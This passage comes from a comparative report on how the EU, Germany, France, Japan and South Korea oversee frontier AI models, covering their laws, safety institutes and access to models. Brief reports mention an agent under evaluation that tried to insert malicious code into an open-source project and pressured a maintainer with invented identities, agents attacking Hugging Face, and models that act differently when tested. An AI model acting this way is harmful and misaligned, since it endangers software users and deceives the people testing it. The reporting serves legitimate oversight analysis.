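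People who prioritise legal powers can point out that voluntary access lasts only as long as everyone finds it convenient, as Britain found in September 2026. If a developer's answer is unsatisfactory, the AI Office can make a formal demand, evaluate the model and eventually order its withdrawal. Developers know this from the start, so the powers may affect their behaviour even if the Commission never uses the strongest ones.

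Christoph finds some support for this in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened cases against several large platforms within months of gaining the power to do so. None led to a fine in the first year, but companies that might have treated compliance as a formality began to take it more seriously. A statute also applies to companies that dislike the regulator. Meta could refuse to sign the Code, but it still has to meet the AI Act's requirements if it sells a general-purpose model in Europe.

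The same precedent supports the reply that legal power has little practical effect without expertise or timely access. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against the social network X, in December 2025, two years after opening the case. A leading developer may release several generations of models in that time. The procedure under the AI Act could be quicker, but a request, a reply, a dialogue and an evaluation could still easily take longer than a model stays at the frontier, and a withdrawal order is of little use once the developer has replaced the model.

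Even before the Commission makes a demand, its officials need enough expertise to know which documents to ask for and to recognise when a safety report leaves out an important test. Otherwise, Christoph warns, the law may produce paperwork that meets its requirements without establishing whether a model is safe. The AI Office judged the voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate, so it evidently does not accept whatever it receives. But finding gaps in documents is easier than testing a frontier model that may behave differently when it detects a test.

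British access has so far been more useful than European law for catching dangerous flaws before launch. The law is more useful afterwards, when a developer disputes a finding or declines to fix a problem, because the Commission can then order a change that British ministers could only request. The EU would probably gain more at present from better testers and earlier access than from further powers. The Commission would need strong test results to defend an order to withdraw a model against a very rich company's challenge in court.

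## Germany and France: national bodies under a common European law

Germany and France apply the same AI Act, and in both countries only the EU's AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Any difference in how the two countries oversee frontier models must therefore come from what each government wanted from the Act and what it has built at home since. Their positions in 2023 were similar, as both wanted a lighter regime than the one they eventually accepted. Each now has a safety institute, but neither institute can compel a developer to do anything, and neither has announced a test of an unreleased model.

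### The joint paper of November 2023

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in 2021, focused on uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. ChatGPT came out the following year. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the developers of foundation models, then the usual name for what the Act calls general-purpose models. By October the negotiators seemed to be settling on a tiered scheme, with the heaviest duties for the most powerful models.

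France, Germany and Italy broke with this in early November. At a technical meeting in Brussels, their representatives rejected binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's officials left early. About a week later, Reuters obtained a joint paper in which the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications, not the underlying technology.

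Their scheme had four parts:

1. Each developer would write a model card, a document describing what its model can do, where it fails and how the developer tested it.
2. A European AI body could help to draft guidelines and check whether developers followed them.
3. A developer that broke the code would face no penalty at first.
4. If breaches continued after a certain period, governments could add sanctions.

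Despite the word "mandatory", a developer could have ignored the code for some time without penalty. A law like this would score 1 for legal basis and 0 for power to act, while the EU now scores 2 for both.

France and Germany each had a young company in this market. Mistral AI, founded in Paris in April 2023, raised €105 million within two months and published its first model that September. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised the company, held shares in it and campaigned against strict rules for foundation models. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, sold language models to German companies and public authorities. In the same week as the Brussels meeting, it announced a funding round of about $500 million, with SAP, Bosch and the Schwarz retail group among the investors.

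The companies reasonably complained that documentation and testing cost a start-up far more, relative to its size, than they cost Google. But if developers had no obligations, the burden would fall on their customers. A small firm that built a medical tool on someone else's model would have to prove the tool safe without knowing how the developer had trained or tested the model. For this reason, the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, wanted developers to share the burden.

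Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that kept binding duties, with heavier ones for models above the Act's training threshold. It also kept the codes as a way for companies to show compliance, and excused openly published models from some of the documentation unless they posed a systemic risk. Mistral published its models openly at the time, and none came near the threshold, so France won most of what Mistral needed in the short run even though it failed to keep binding duties out of the Act. President Macron still complained a few days later that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce. France held out until the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 2 February 2024.

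Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. It also announced a flagship model that it did not publish openly. Some members of the European Parliament were angry because they had heard for months that the Act endangered an independent European champion. Mistral kept growing, and in September 2025 a funding round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, valued the company at €11.7 billion. Euronews' *Mistral publie son dernier modèle d'IA, donnant aux sociétés plus de contrôle* (2026) reports that Mistral released another model in October 2026.

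Aleph Alpha, by contrast, gave up competing to build the largest general-purpose models in 2024 and turned to software that helps companies and public authorities use AI. The duties for developers did not apply until August 2025, so they can't have caused this change, although the prospect of them may have worried investors. Both companies later signed the EU's Code of Practice.

### Coordination or protection

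The joint paper partly resembled the negotiated coordination that the market-type theory predicts for Germany, since firms would set detailed standards within a public framework and officials would hold penalties in reserve. But it gave no role to the business associations on which Hall and Soskice's kind of coordination depends. It relied on each developer's own account of its model, with some checking by a public body, and so had more in common with the accord that American companies signed at the White House in 2026.

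The list of signatories also fits the theory poorly. Germany was the only coordinated economy among the three, and Schmidt and Thatcher put France and Italy in the state-influenced group. Governments with different economic systems asked for the same thing in the same fortnight, so those systems are unlikely to be the main reason.

The wish to protect national firms explains the timing better, at least in France. Mistral had become a serious company between Parliament's vote in June and the revolt in November, and a former minister was arguing on its behalf. This gives some support to the theory's prediction that close ties shield firms from scrutiny. But the French ties were between individuals rather than through an association, much like those between American executives and President Trump, so shielding does not seem to require a coordinated economy.

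Two facts suggest that protectionism does not fully explain the three governments' position. Italy had no company comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha, so its government must have had other motives, such as a general dislike of regulation or a wish to act with its larger partners. The three governments also turned down an exemption that a purely protectionist government would probably have accepted. Under that suggestion, the code would at first have bound only the largest providers, most of them American, but the governments thought that customers might trust smaller European companies less if those companies were exempt.

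The German case is more mixed than the French one. German product law has long regulated finished goods such as machines and medical devices, and officials used to that approach would want to regulate uses of AI but not the models themselves. On balance, the paper was mostly an attempt to protect firms that France and Germany hoped would become important. The other member states and Parliament then gave both countries a stronger law than either government had asked for, so the EU's high scores for legal basis and power to act are weak evidence of German or French preferences.

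### Later attempts to loosen the Act

Both governments have since tried to slow the Act down. In February 2025, Macron called for simpler European rules, more in line with the rest of the world, at an AI summit in Paris. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In November 2025, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany jointly asked for a 12-month delay to the rules on high-risk uses. The Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus the next day, and the final delay was at least as long as the two governments had requested.

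This joint request is better evidence of German economic interests than the 2023 paper. Germany has many manufacturers that put AI into machinery, cars and medical equipment, and the high-risk rules affect them directly. It has much less at stake in the rules on frontier models. The companies also had a practical argument for delay, because the technical standards for compliance were unfinished.

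The French government has helped French developers through measures unrelated to the Act. In June 2026 it barred officials from using tools such as ChatGPT and required them to use a French model, to protect sensitive data, according to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026). The reason is plausible, and the White House's export controls on Anthropic that month made dependence on American models look even riskier. But the state now has an interest in the success of a supplier whose models its own experts may have to criticise.

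### Who supervises AI in Germany

Germany named its AI Act authorities almost a year after the August 2025 deadline, partly because its governing coalition had collapsed in November 2024. The national law, known as KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026 and made the Federal Network Agency, or Bundesnetzagentur, the central authority (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The agency already regulated telecoms, post and energy. It now also takes complaints about AI, coordinates the other authorities, and supervises sensitive uses in areas such as education, critical infrastructure and worker management. It also runs a sandbox where smaller companies can test products under official guidance.

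Other regulators supervise AI in the sectors they already oversee, such as the financial regulator BaFin in finance and the states' media authorities in the media. The Bundesnetzagentur says companies can therefore "keep the contact persons they are already familiar with". This fits Hall and Soskice's description of a coordinated economy quite well, since Germany is using established relationships for a new purpose. Bitkom, one of the country's largest digital industry associations, welcomed the law in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) because companies would finally know who was responsible for what.

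The agency's resources are modest. In its bill, published by the Bundestag, the government estimated that the agency would need 33.2 posts for its specialist AI work and about €6.2 million a year, including overheads. The staff will mostly deal with uses of AI, since the AI Office is responsible for frontier models and for developers' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT.

The agency has one indirect route to a frontier model. When it needs help with its own supervision, it can ask the Commission to use its powers over the model's developer (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). The Commission decides whether to act.

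The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity regulator, deals more directly with frontier models. Hesse (2026), in *Bundesregierung*, reports that the BSI examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The BSI also expects AI to shorten the time organisations have to fix a known flaw before someone exploits it. But its enforcement powers concern information security in general and do not let it approve or ban an AI model.

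Standards bodies are the most coordinated part of the German arrangement. DIN, a private association that the government recognises as the national standards body, and DKE, its counterpart for electrical technology, bring companies and researchers together to agree on technical rules. They also send experts to the European committees writing standards for the AI Act. A company that follows the finished standards will be legally presumed to comply with the Act. Industry therefore writes much of the detail, as the theory predicts. But France and Ireland, a liberal market economy, also take part through their own standards bodies, and the standards concern high-risk uses. For frontier models, the Code of Practice, written by independent experts, serves in place of such standards.

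### Germany's institute

Germany was slow to set up a safety institute. In March 2025, Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, complained that only Germany and Italy were still missing from the international network of institutes. After Anthropic's Mythos caused a public debate about attacks on the German financial system, the government's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create the institute, called DE-AISI. Germany had endorsed the idea more than two years earlier at a summit in Seoul. The formal announcement came on 31 August.

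DE-AISI started as a "virtual" institute in Berlin, with no legal existence of its own. The digital and interior ministries set it up together, according to Invest in Berlin. The BSI handles security, mainly cyberattacks, and the Federal Network Agency handles safety. The institute, which has no regulatory role, is to assess the risks and opportunities of advanced models, advise the government, and pass security findings on to businesses and the public. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) adds that it will examine laws for use in a crisis.

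The government had no concrete long-term plans for the AI safety institute's organisation, staff or money in late October, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). Proposals from outside government range from €60 million a year to at least €75 million, about the size of the British institute's budget. The headline figure of €250 million for safe AI that appeared in October is the upper limit of a contract for AI platform services, as Hesse explains.

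Pralle and colleagues propose making the institute a company wholly owned by the federal government. Ordinary public pay rules would make it hard to compete for researchers, and annual budgets are poorly suited to a field where priorities change within weeks. SPRIND, the federal innovation agency, already has this legal form and a special law that lets it pay more and carry over 30% of its yearly funding. The change would improve the institute's capacity more than its independence, because the government would appoint the director and could issue instructions.

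The institute's relationship with regulators is a harder problem. Developers might refuse to confide in DE-AISI if the Federal Network Agency, which helps run it, could pass their information to the Commission. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute might give regulators only general findings that do not identify a developer. Bitkom also wants a research body well separated from enforcement. By contrast, Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, argues that the institute may do impressive research that has no effect unless there is a formal route from a serious finding to an authority that can act.

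Both concerns are sound, but a strict version of the first proposal would defeat the second, because an official can't order a company to fix a dangerous model without knowing which model it is. Germany could keep routine results confidential and agree with developers in advance on a narrow class of findings that must go to the AI Office. Some developers would probably share less under that rule, but it would still be better than leaving testers to decide during an emergency whether to break a promise of confidentiality.

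Wählisch also warns that testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026 an agent under evaluation by the British institute tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure one of its maintainers. The testers had given it internet access and were not actively monitoring it. A new institute with few staff could easily make the same mistake.

Bitkom has had some influence on DE-AISI, but it is limited. The association got the non-regulatory mandate it asked for, but researchers and others had asked for the same thing. It also wanted a narrow focus on frontier models and national security, whereas the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted the institute to cover matters such as privacy and AI in employment. The government has promised to broaden the institute's remit in a second phase but has not yet said how far. The developer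 OpenAI has also lobbied directly, without going through an association. *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register, supports a German institute and offers the company's experience from abroad.

### France's INESIA

France began about a year and a half earlier. The National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, or INESIA, opened on 31 January 2025, according to LNE (2025), shortly before the Paris summit. It combines teams from four public bodies:

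- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government unit of data experts who help regulators examine digital platforms

The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

INESIA is an arrangement between existing organisations and not a separate legal entity, which largely explains its lack of regulatory powers. A body that can fine companies or demand their documents normally needs a statute, and France created INESIA without one. Such a statute would also have added little, since the AI Office enforces the rules on models and existing French authorities were due to supervise uses. INESIA can support them with technical advice. The arrangement also had the practical advantage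 that France could start with people it already employed. LNE alone had evaluated AI systems more than 1,500 times over 15 years, although that work included image processing and robotics and was not mainly about frontier models.

INESIA presented its work at a scientific meeting on 7 December 2026. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four areas: cyberattacks, AI agents, sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and manipulation of information. On cyberattacks, testers measured how far models could contribute to an attack on a computer system, and ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report. In biology and chemistry, they measured what sensitive knowledge models would share. They also examined how models respond to competing narratives in public debate, which interests the government because it is worried about foreign propaganda.

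ANSSI names no models or developers in this account, so the results are hard to compare with the British ones. For 2027, INESIA plans to improve its methods, follow incidents and build its own expertise in attacking models to expose their weaknesses. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) describes a €13.5 million evaluation programme that Inria launched in September 2026, from which INESIA should also benefit. The sum is useful for research but far below the British institute's annual budget.

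### Agreements with developers

Neither institute has announced an agreement with an American or domestic developer for access to models before release. The BSI has discussed Mythos with Anthropic but had not tested it by late October, according to Hesse. France might have a confidential arrangement, given its institute's ties to the defence secretariat, but there is no public sign of one. Both countries also exchange information with the AI Office and Britain. They may learn of a danger this way, but they depend on what their partners can and will share.

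The table separates national bodies from what Germany and France have through the EU. The capacity scores are the least certain because neither government has published how many people test frontier models.

| Measure | Germany | France | Both, through the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Legal basis | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Power to act on findings | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Independence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
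| Capacity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

France deserves slightly more credit for capacity than its equal score with Germany suggests, because it has published tests and Germany has not. Its score for independence is precarious because the directorate that helps steer INESIA also promotes French industry. The German institute has a similar problem, and there is less of a record to judge it by.

On this evidence, Germany's coordinated economy has not given its government better access than the French government has. The trust prediction is hard to test in Germany, however, because it depends on a developer belonging to the national network, and Germany has had no leading developer of general-purpose models since Aleph Alpha changed course. France has Mistral. INESIA can download and test the models Mistral publishes without permission, but only once they are available to everyone else. If Mistral began showing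 INESIA its models before release, that would be some evidence that close ties between a state and a firm can produce access as well as protection.

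## Japan and South Korea: guidance in one, a binding statute in the other

Japan, the other coordinated economy in this comparison, writes its own AI law, unlike Germany, so it is a better test of what such an economy does when it can choose freely. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 calls for companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalties for those that don't. South Korea, where large business groups also have close ties to the state, passed a statute with safety duties for developers and fines for ignoring official orders. The two systems differ less in practice than in law, because South Korea has put most enforcement on hold until at least January 2027, and neither country's safety institute seems to have tested a frontier model before its release.

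### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The International Bar Association's *Japan’s emerging framework for responsible AI* describes the Act as one of three parts of a non-binding system. The Act sets the direction, the AI Guidelines for Business turn general principles into practice, and further guidance explains how older laws on copyright and personal data apply to AI.

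Most of the Act is about promoting AI. It aims to keep research capacity in Japan and make Japanese industry more competitive, although it also acknowledges that misuse could lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Four articles matter most for oversight, in the English text published as Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025):

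- Article 7 says that companies using AI in their business, including those that develop AI products, must cooperate with government measures.
- Article 13 tells the government to issue guidelines that follow international norms.
- Article 16 tells it to analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice based on what it learns.
- Article 25 lets the AI Strategic Headquarters, a body of cabinet ministers chaired by the prime minister, ask a company for cooperation when this is particularly necessary.

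The Act has no special rules for frontier models. Its wording is firmer for companies than for citizens, who only have to "endeavor" to cooperate, but a company that refuses faces no fine. A developer could therefore decline to tell the headquarters how it had tested a new model. On the scale used here, a law with duties but no penalties scores 1 for legal basis.

Bad publicity is the most likely sanction, though its legal basis is weak. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says the government may disclose the name of a company that violates its obligations. The Act has no clause on naming companies, but officials could probably rely on its broad wording, which lets the government "provide information" and take "other necessary measures". A company that objected to being named could reasonably argue that parliament should have been more explicit.

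Other Japanese laws do bind AI companies. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) cites the Act on the Protection of Personal Information as one example. A developer that mishandled personal data could face legal consequences, but data protection law does little to prevent a model from helping someone attack a power grid.

### The tradition of administrative guidance

Article 16 belongs to a much older Japanese practice called administrative guidance, in which a ministry asks a company to do something that no law requires. The company usually agrees because it will need the ministry's goodwill later. In the decades after the Second World War, officials could often back up a request with their control over licences or imports. In 1965 the trade ministry asked steelmakers to cut production, and Sumitomo Metal refused. The ministry threatened to restrict the company's imports of coking coal, and Sumitomo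 gave way.

Japan has since limited this kind of pressure through its Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, which treats compliance with guidance as voluntary and forbids officials to punish a company for refusing. But a company may still worry about its next application to the same ministry, so guidance probably still carries more weight than an ordinary request.

This is close to how Hall and Soskice think coordination works, since both sides expect to deal with each other for years. It should work best on Japanese banks, manufacturers and telecoms companies. American AI developers have a much shorter history with Japanese ministries and need little from them apart from government contracts and some goodwill in a large market.

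Japan's non-binding approach may still have some effect. In *Opening our Tokyo office*, Anthropic announced a memorandum with Japan's safety institute. The same week, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who thanked him for the company's cooperation on safety and said she hoped for further investment. A company in Anthropic's position has good commercial reasons to answer officials' questions, at least when the answers are not too embarrassing.

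### An institute with twelve sponsors

The Japan AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024. Its host is the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body supervised by the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in its work, including the defence, health, farming and transport ministries and the police, according to the institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). The IPA and four public research bodies are formal partners. The Cabinet Office runs a conference at which they discuss government policy, and a separate steering committee deals with the institute's own plans.

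This arrangement gives the institute contacts across the government, but it is slow. In the *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute calls itself a "virtual organization" and says its many layers of governance make it hard to respond flexibly and promptly. Its partners also have different rules for handling information, which would be a serious problem if a developer sent the institute a confidential model. Limits on civil servants' pay also make recruitment harder.

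In March 2026 the institute had about 30 full-time and part-time staff, less than a third of the number of technical specialists now at Britain's institute. Some of the 30 also work for the IPA or a research partner. According to the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan for strengthening the institute dated 7 April, the institute lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models. It did not check models for hidden back doors or deliberate malfunctions. Its partners had useful expertise, but it could not direct their research and mostly used what they had already produced. The Cabinet Office concluded that, because it lacked people and money, the institute had ended up providing only guides for companies.

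Those guides are the institute's main achievement. One lists what a company should examine when evaluating an AI system. Another explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and now comes with detailed procedures based on a trial. The institute has also published advice on data quality, responding to incidents and appointing a chief AI officer. In September 2025 it released a free testing tool with its source code. According to the Cabinet Office, the institute could not make tools itself and had contracted out such work to NEC and other companies.

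The guides suit a firm that wants to offer its customers a chatbot. They are less useful for deciding whether a new frontier model is too dangerous to release, because the developer makes that decision and has far more expertise than the institute.

In December 2025 Takaichi ordered an expansion of Japan's institute to about 200 people, to match the British institute. A committee of her party, the Liberal Democratic Party, wanted developers around the world to ask Japan's institute to evaluate their frontier models before announcing them. The government allocated ¥8.8 billion in a supplementary budget (about £44 million at the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's plan), up from ¥380 million in the equivalent budget a year earlier.

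The April plan aimed for 60 staff within about a year and 100 within about three, half of what the prime minister had asked for. The new money would pay for Japanese-language tests, guidelines for AI agents and research on robots, but only for a study of the advance evaluation of frontier models, as a step towards building a test facility. The party committee had also asked for stable yearly funding, since a supplementary budget is a poor way to pay salaries for long.

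The institute's independence is another concern. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at SOMPO Holdings, an insurance group. This conflict of interest would be more serious if SOMPO developed frontier AI. The institute's role under the April plan is more of a problem. It is meant to help make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and testers with that goal might be reluctant to publish findings that would deter customers.

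### Access to the models of 2026

In its March 2026 survey of its work, the institute reports a formal agreement with only one developer, Anthropic. In a memorandum of cooperation signed on 29 October 2025, the two agreed to share information about evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on where the technology was going. As the Cabinet Office describes it, the memorandum does not provide for access to unreleased models. However, the April plan mentions evaluating new products from companies that have signed such memoranda, so the agreement may eventually lead to such access.

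By April 2026, the institute had clearly not tested any frontier model before its release, since the government said the institute could not yet evaluate models at all. It does not seem to have announced such a test since. It has taken part in joint exercises run by the international network of safety institutes, but that is different from examining a developer's unreleased model.

Other parts of the Japanese government have had more success in getting access to Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted since April. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave access to about 150 more companies and organisations in over 15 countries. Japan's finance minister confirmed that her government and several Japanese financial institutions were among them, as Jiji Press reported in *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*.

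Japan was given access to Anthropic's Mythos to defend its computer systems, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). A bank that uses Mythos to find flaws in its own software may learn very little about how easily a criminal could get round the model's safeguards. To find that out, testers would need time to attack the model itself, and probably help from Anthropic. The access was also fragile, since Washington's export controls of 12 June presumably cut the Japanese users off for a while.

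Google has since offered Japanese agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators early access to Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*. The government also plans to ask American developers for early data on software vulnerabilities (iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*). Japan is getting better at obtaining advance warning and tools from American companies, but so far its cyber defenders have gained much more than the institute. Its safety testers could also benefit if developers came to trust Japanese officials with sensitive models.

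### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the act's rules into three groups. Companies must be open about their use of generative AI, meet extra requirements for "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields, and follow safety rules for frontier models. The groups can overlap. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that a very capable model used in a sensitive field would have to meet both the safety and high-impact rules.

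Article 32 contains the safety duties for frontier models. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, set out the details in a draft notice. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that the duties generally apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 calculations that also meet certain risk criteria. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, manage incidents and submit the results to the ministry.

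California and New York use the same threshold. Korean companies have mostly trained much smaller models than the leading American companies, so these duties probably fall mainly on foreign developers. To make the law enforceable against them, the ministry requires large overseas companies such as OpenAI and Google to appoint a representative in South Korea, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

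| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| Special duties for frontier models | None | Assess and reduce risks, manage incidents, submit results |
| Computing threshold | None | 10^26 calculations, with further risk criteria |
| Getting information from a company | Officials can ask | The ministry can investigate and inspect |
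| If a company does not comply | Guidance, advice and perhaps bad publicity | An order to correct the problem, then a fine |
| Maximum fine | None | 30 million won, about $20,300 |
| Host of the safety institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |

The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to correct it. A company risks a fine if it disobeys the order, refuses an inspection or fails to appoint a local representative, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The act imposes no criminal penalties.

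Even the maximum fine, $20,300, is tiny. California's is about 50 times as high, and the EU's is higher still. A company the size of Google would spend more than $20,300 on lawyers to review the ministry's order. The order may be more of a deterrent than the fine, since few companies want to tell their customers that they are defying a government. The International Trade Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, also refers to "suspension" orders. If the ministry could use one to take a model off the market until the developer complied, it would have much more power than the fines suggest. It is less clear that the ministry could stop a model whose developer had followed every rule.

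### Fines on hold

The ministry has promised to defer both investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm to society, such as deaths or human rights violations. These exceptions mostly allow officials to act after harm has occurred. They might not cover a dangerous frontier model that had not yet caused harm, even though Article 32 is meant to catch such models early.

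*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. Companies therefore already have to comply with the Act, although they are unlikely to be fined if they don't. So South Korea scores 1 for legal basis, and could move to 2 when the fines begin.

Critics think the delay defeats the purpose of the law. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the Act's implementing decree postpones its consequences and narrows its reach. It quotes ministry documents describing the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also renamed the Act's central body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, which the article takes as a sign that growth now matters more than oversight.

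There is a fair case for some delay, because the ministry was still consulting on the decree a month before the Act took effect and smaller companies needed time to find out whether it covered them. The case is much weaker for frontier developers, which are few and rich, and most of which already write similar safety documents for California or the EU. The ministry could have given start-ups a year's grace and enforced Article 32 from the start. According to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, officials have said they may extend the grace period, so the fines may not start in January 2027 either.

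### The Korean institute

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory. The AI Basic Act later gave it a legal basis and the task of evaluating AI safety. Japan's institute has no such basis, since the AI Promotion Act does not mention it.

The statute makes the Korean institute harder to abolish, but it has not made the institute a leading tester. At the end of 2025, the institute helped evaluate Kanana Essence 1.5, a fairly small model from the Korean internet company Kakao. It does not appear to have announced a test of an unreleased American model. When Japan's Cabinet Office sorted other countries' approaches in April 2026, it grouped South Korea with Singapore and Canada, as countries that work through open-source tools and the research community, rather than with the EU, despite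 the similarities between the Korean and EU laws.

Developers' reports under Article 32 could give Korean officials information that Japanese officials can only request. To use the reports well, the ministry will need people who can tell a thorough risk assessment from a vague one, and the institute is the obvious place to find them. But, as in Germany, developers may share less with an institute that also helps a regulator.

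### Does soft law work?

Japan's approach is soft law, meaning rules that guide behaviour without legal penalties. Its supporters stress flexibility. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* links the Act to "agile governance", the Japanese idea that rigid rules written in advance soon become obsolete in a fast-moving field and may hold back innovation. Supporters can also argue that companies care about their reputations, particularly in a country where they deal with the same officials and customers for decades.

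Some evidence supports the argument that guidance can respond faster than a statute. Japan updated its AI Guidelines for Business in April 2025 and again in March 2026. In June 2026, about six months after adopting its national AI plan, it published a draft revision because models such as Mythos had increased the risk of cyberattacks (Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*). South Korea's first fine under its Act, if it imposes one, will come more than two years after the Act was passed. However, frequent revisions to guidelines do not necessarily change what developers do.

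Evidence that reputation changes companies' behaviour is harder to find. The best example may be the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started when it chaired the G7 in 2023. Companies that join publish an account of how they manage the risks of advanced AI. The framework began in early 2025, and 19 companies had joined by late May without any threat of a fine, so public expectations evidently have some effect. But companies with the most to hide can stay out, and those that join choose what to report.

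Access to Anthropic's Mythos is weak evidence for soft law. Japan received access three months before the EU's cybersecurity agency, which might suggest that Anthropic prefers governments that can't fine it. But American export controls may explain the European delay, and Anthropic also gave access to organisations in more than a dozen other countries, which presumably had varied AI laws.

The main weakness of relying on reputation is that someone has to discover the bad behaviour first. The Japanese government can hardly embarrass a developer over an unsafe model if its own institute cannot test the model. Published research and foreign institutes could provide some of the evidence, but Japan would then depend on other countries' testers. The government seems to recognise this, as the April plan says the institute should be able to evaluate AI itself and give technical help in drafting both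 soft and binding law when necessary. Japan may therefore treat soft law as a starting point that it can abandon if companies stop cooperating. The government must also review how the Act is working.

South Korea offers little evidence that binding law works better than guidance, because the ministry has barely begun to enforce the statute. But if a developer hides a serious risk after the grace period, the Korean ministry can issue an order the same week, whereas Japan would have to persuade the company or pass a new law.

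### Close ties and different laws

Japan's oversight is closer to the form predicted for its market type than Germany's is. Japanese officials work out standards with companies and avoid penalties. Eleven IT industry groups have joined the institute's meetings on AI security, and more than 30 organisations take part in its working groups on subjects such as robotics and healthcare. The institute has published several guides but has not tested any unreleased frontier model, roughly as one would expect if Japanese firms keep sensitive matters within their own corporate groups.

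A lack of staff and money could explain the institute's reliance on guides equally well. The Cabinet Office gave that reason, and the government is now trying to fund the ability to inspect models. If a larger institute begins testing frontier models before release, the early reliance on guides will look more like the result of a small budget than of Japanese capitalism. Low penalties are not unique to coordinated economies either, since Britain also relies on voluntary cooperation.

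South Korea's approach is harder to explain by its institutions, which resemble Japan's more than Britain's or America's. It passed a broad statute with a computing threshold, inspections and fines, so close ties between business and the state do not reliably produce laws like Japan's AI Promotion Act, which relies on guidance without penalties.

Defenders of the theory could reply that the Korean state has a tradition of directing business, which makes South Korea more like Schmidt's state-influenced economies than like Japan. They could also point out that the ministry consulted companies and postponed the fines, and that it runs its help desk for the Act through the Korea Software Industry Association. Using a business association to help administer public policy is consistent with Hall and Soskice's account of coordinated market economies.

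The point about the help desk is good, but the reply as a whole makes the theory too easy to defend. If laws with and without penalties both count as signs of coordination, it is hard to imagine a Korean law that would have counted against the theory. The more reasonable conclusion is that close ties may affect how strictly a government enforces its rules without determining whether it writes them into a statute. The ministry's first dispute with a large developer after the grace period would be better evidence, especially if the ministry treated Korean and American companies differently.

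## Canada, Australia and Singapore: safety institutes far from the leading developers

The British and American governments have the best access to unreleased models, and both countries are liberal market economies. Canada and Australia are too, but none of the leading frontier developers has its headquarters in either. Neither government has announced that it tested a frontier model before release, so a liberal market economy is evidently not enough to secure access. Singapore, where the state guides business more actively, has concentrated on tools that let companies test their own AI products. All three countries belong to an international network of safety institutes, which could in principle help them gain access to unreleased models, but the network's first joint tests used models that were already public.

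### Canada's institute and Cohere

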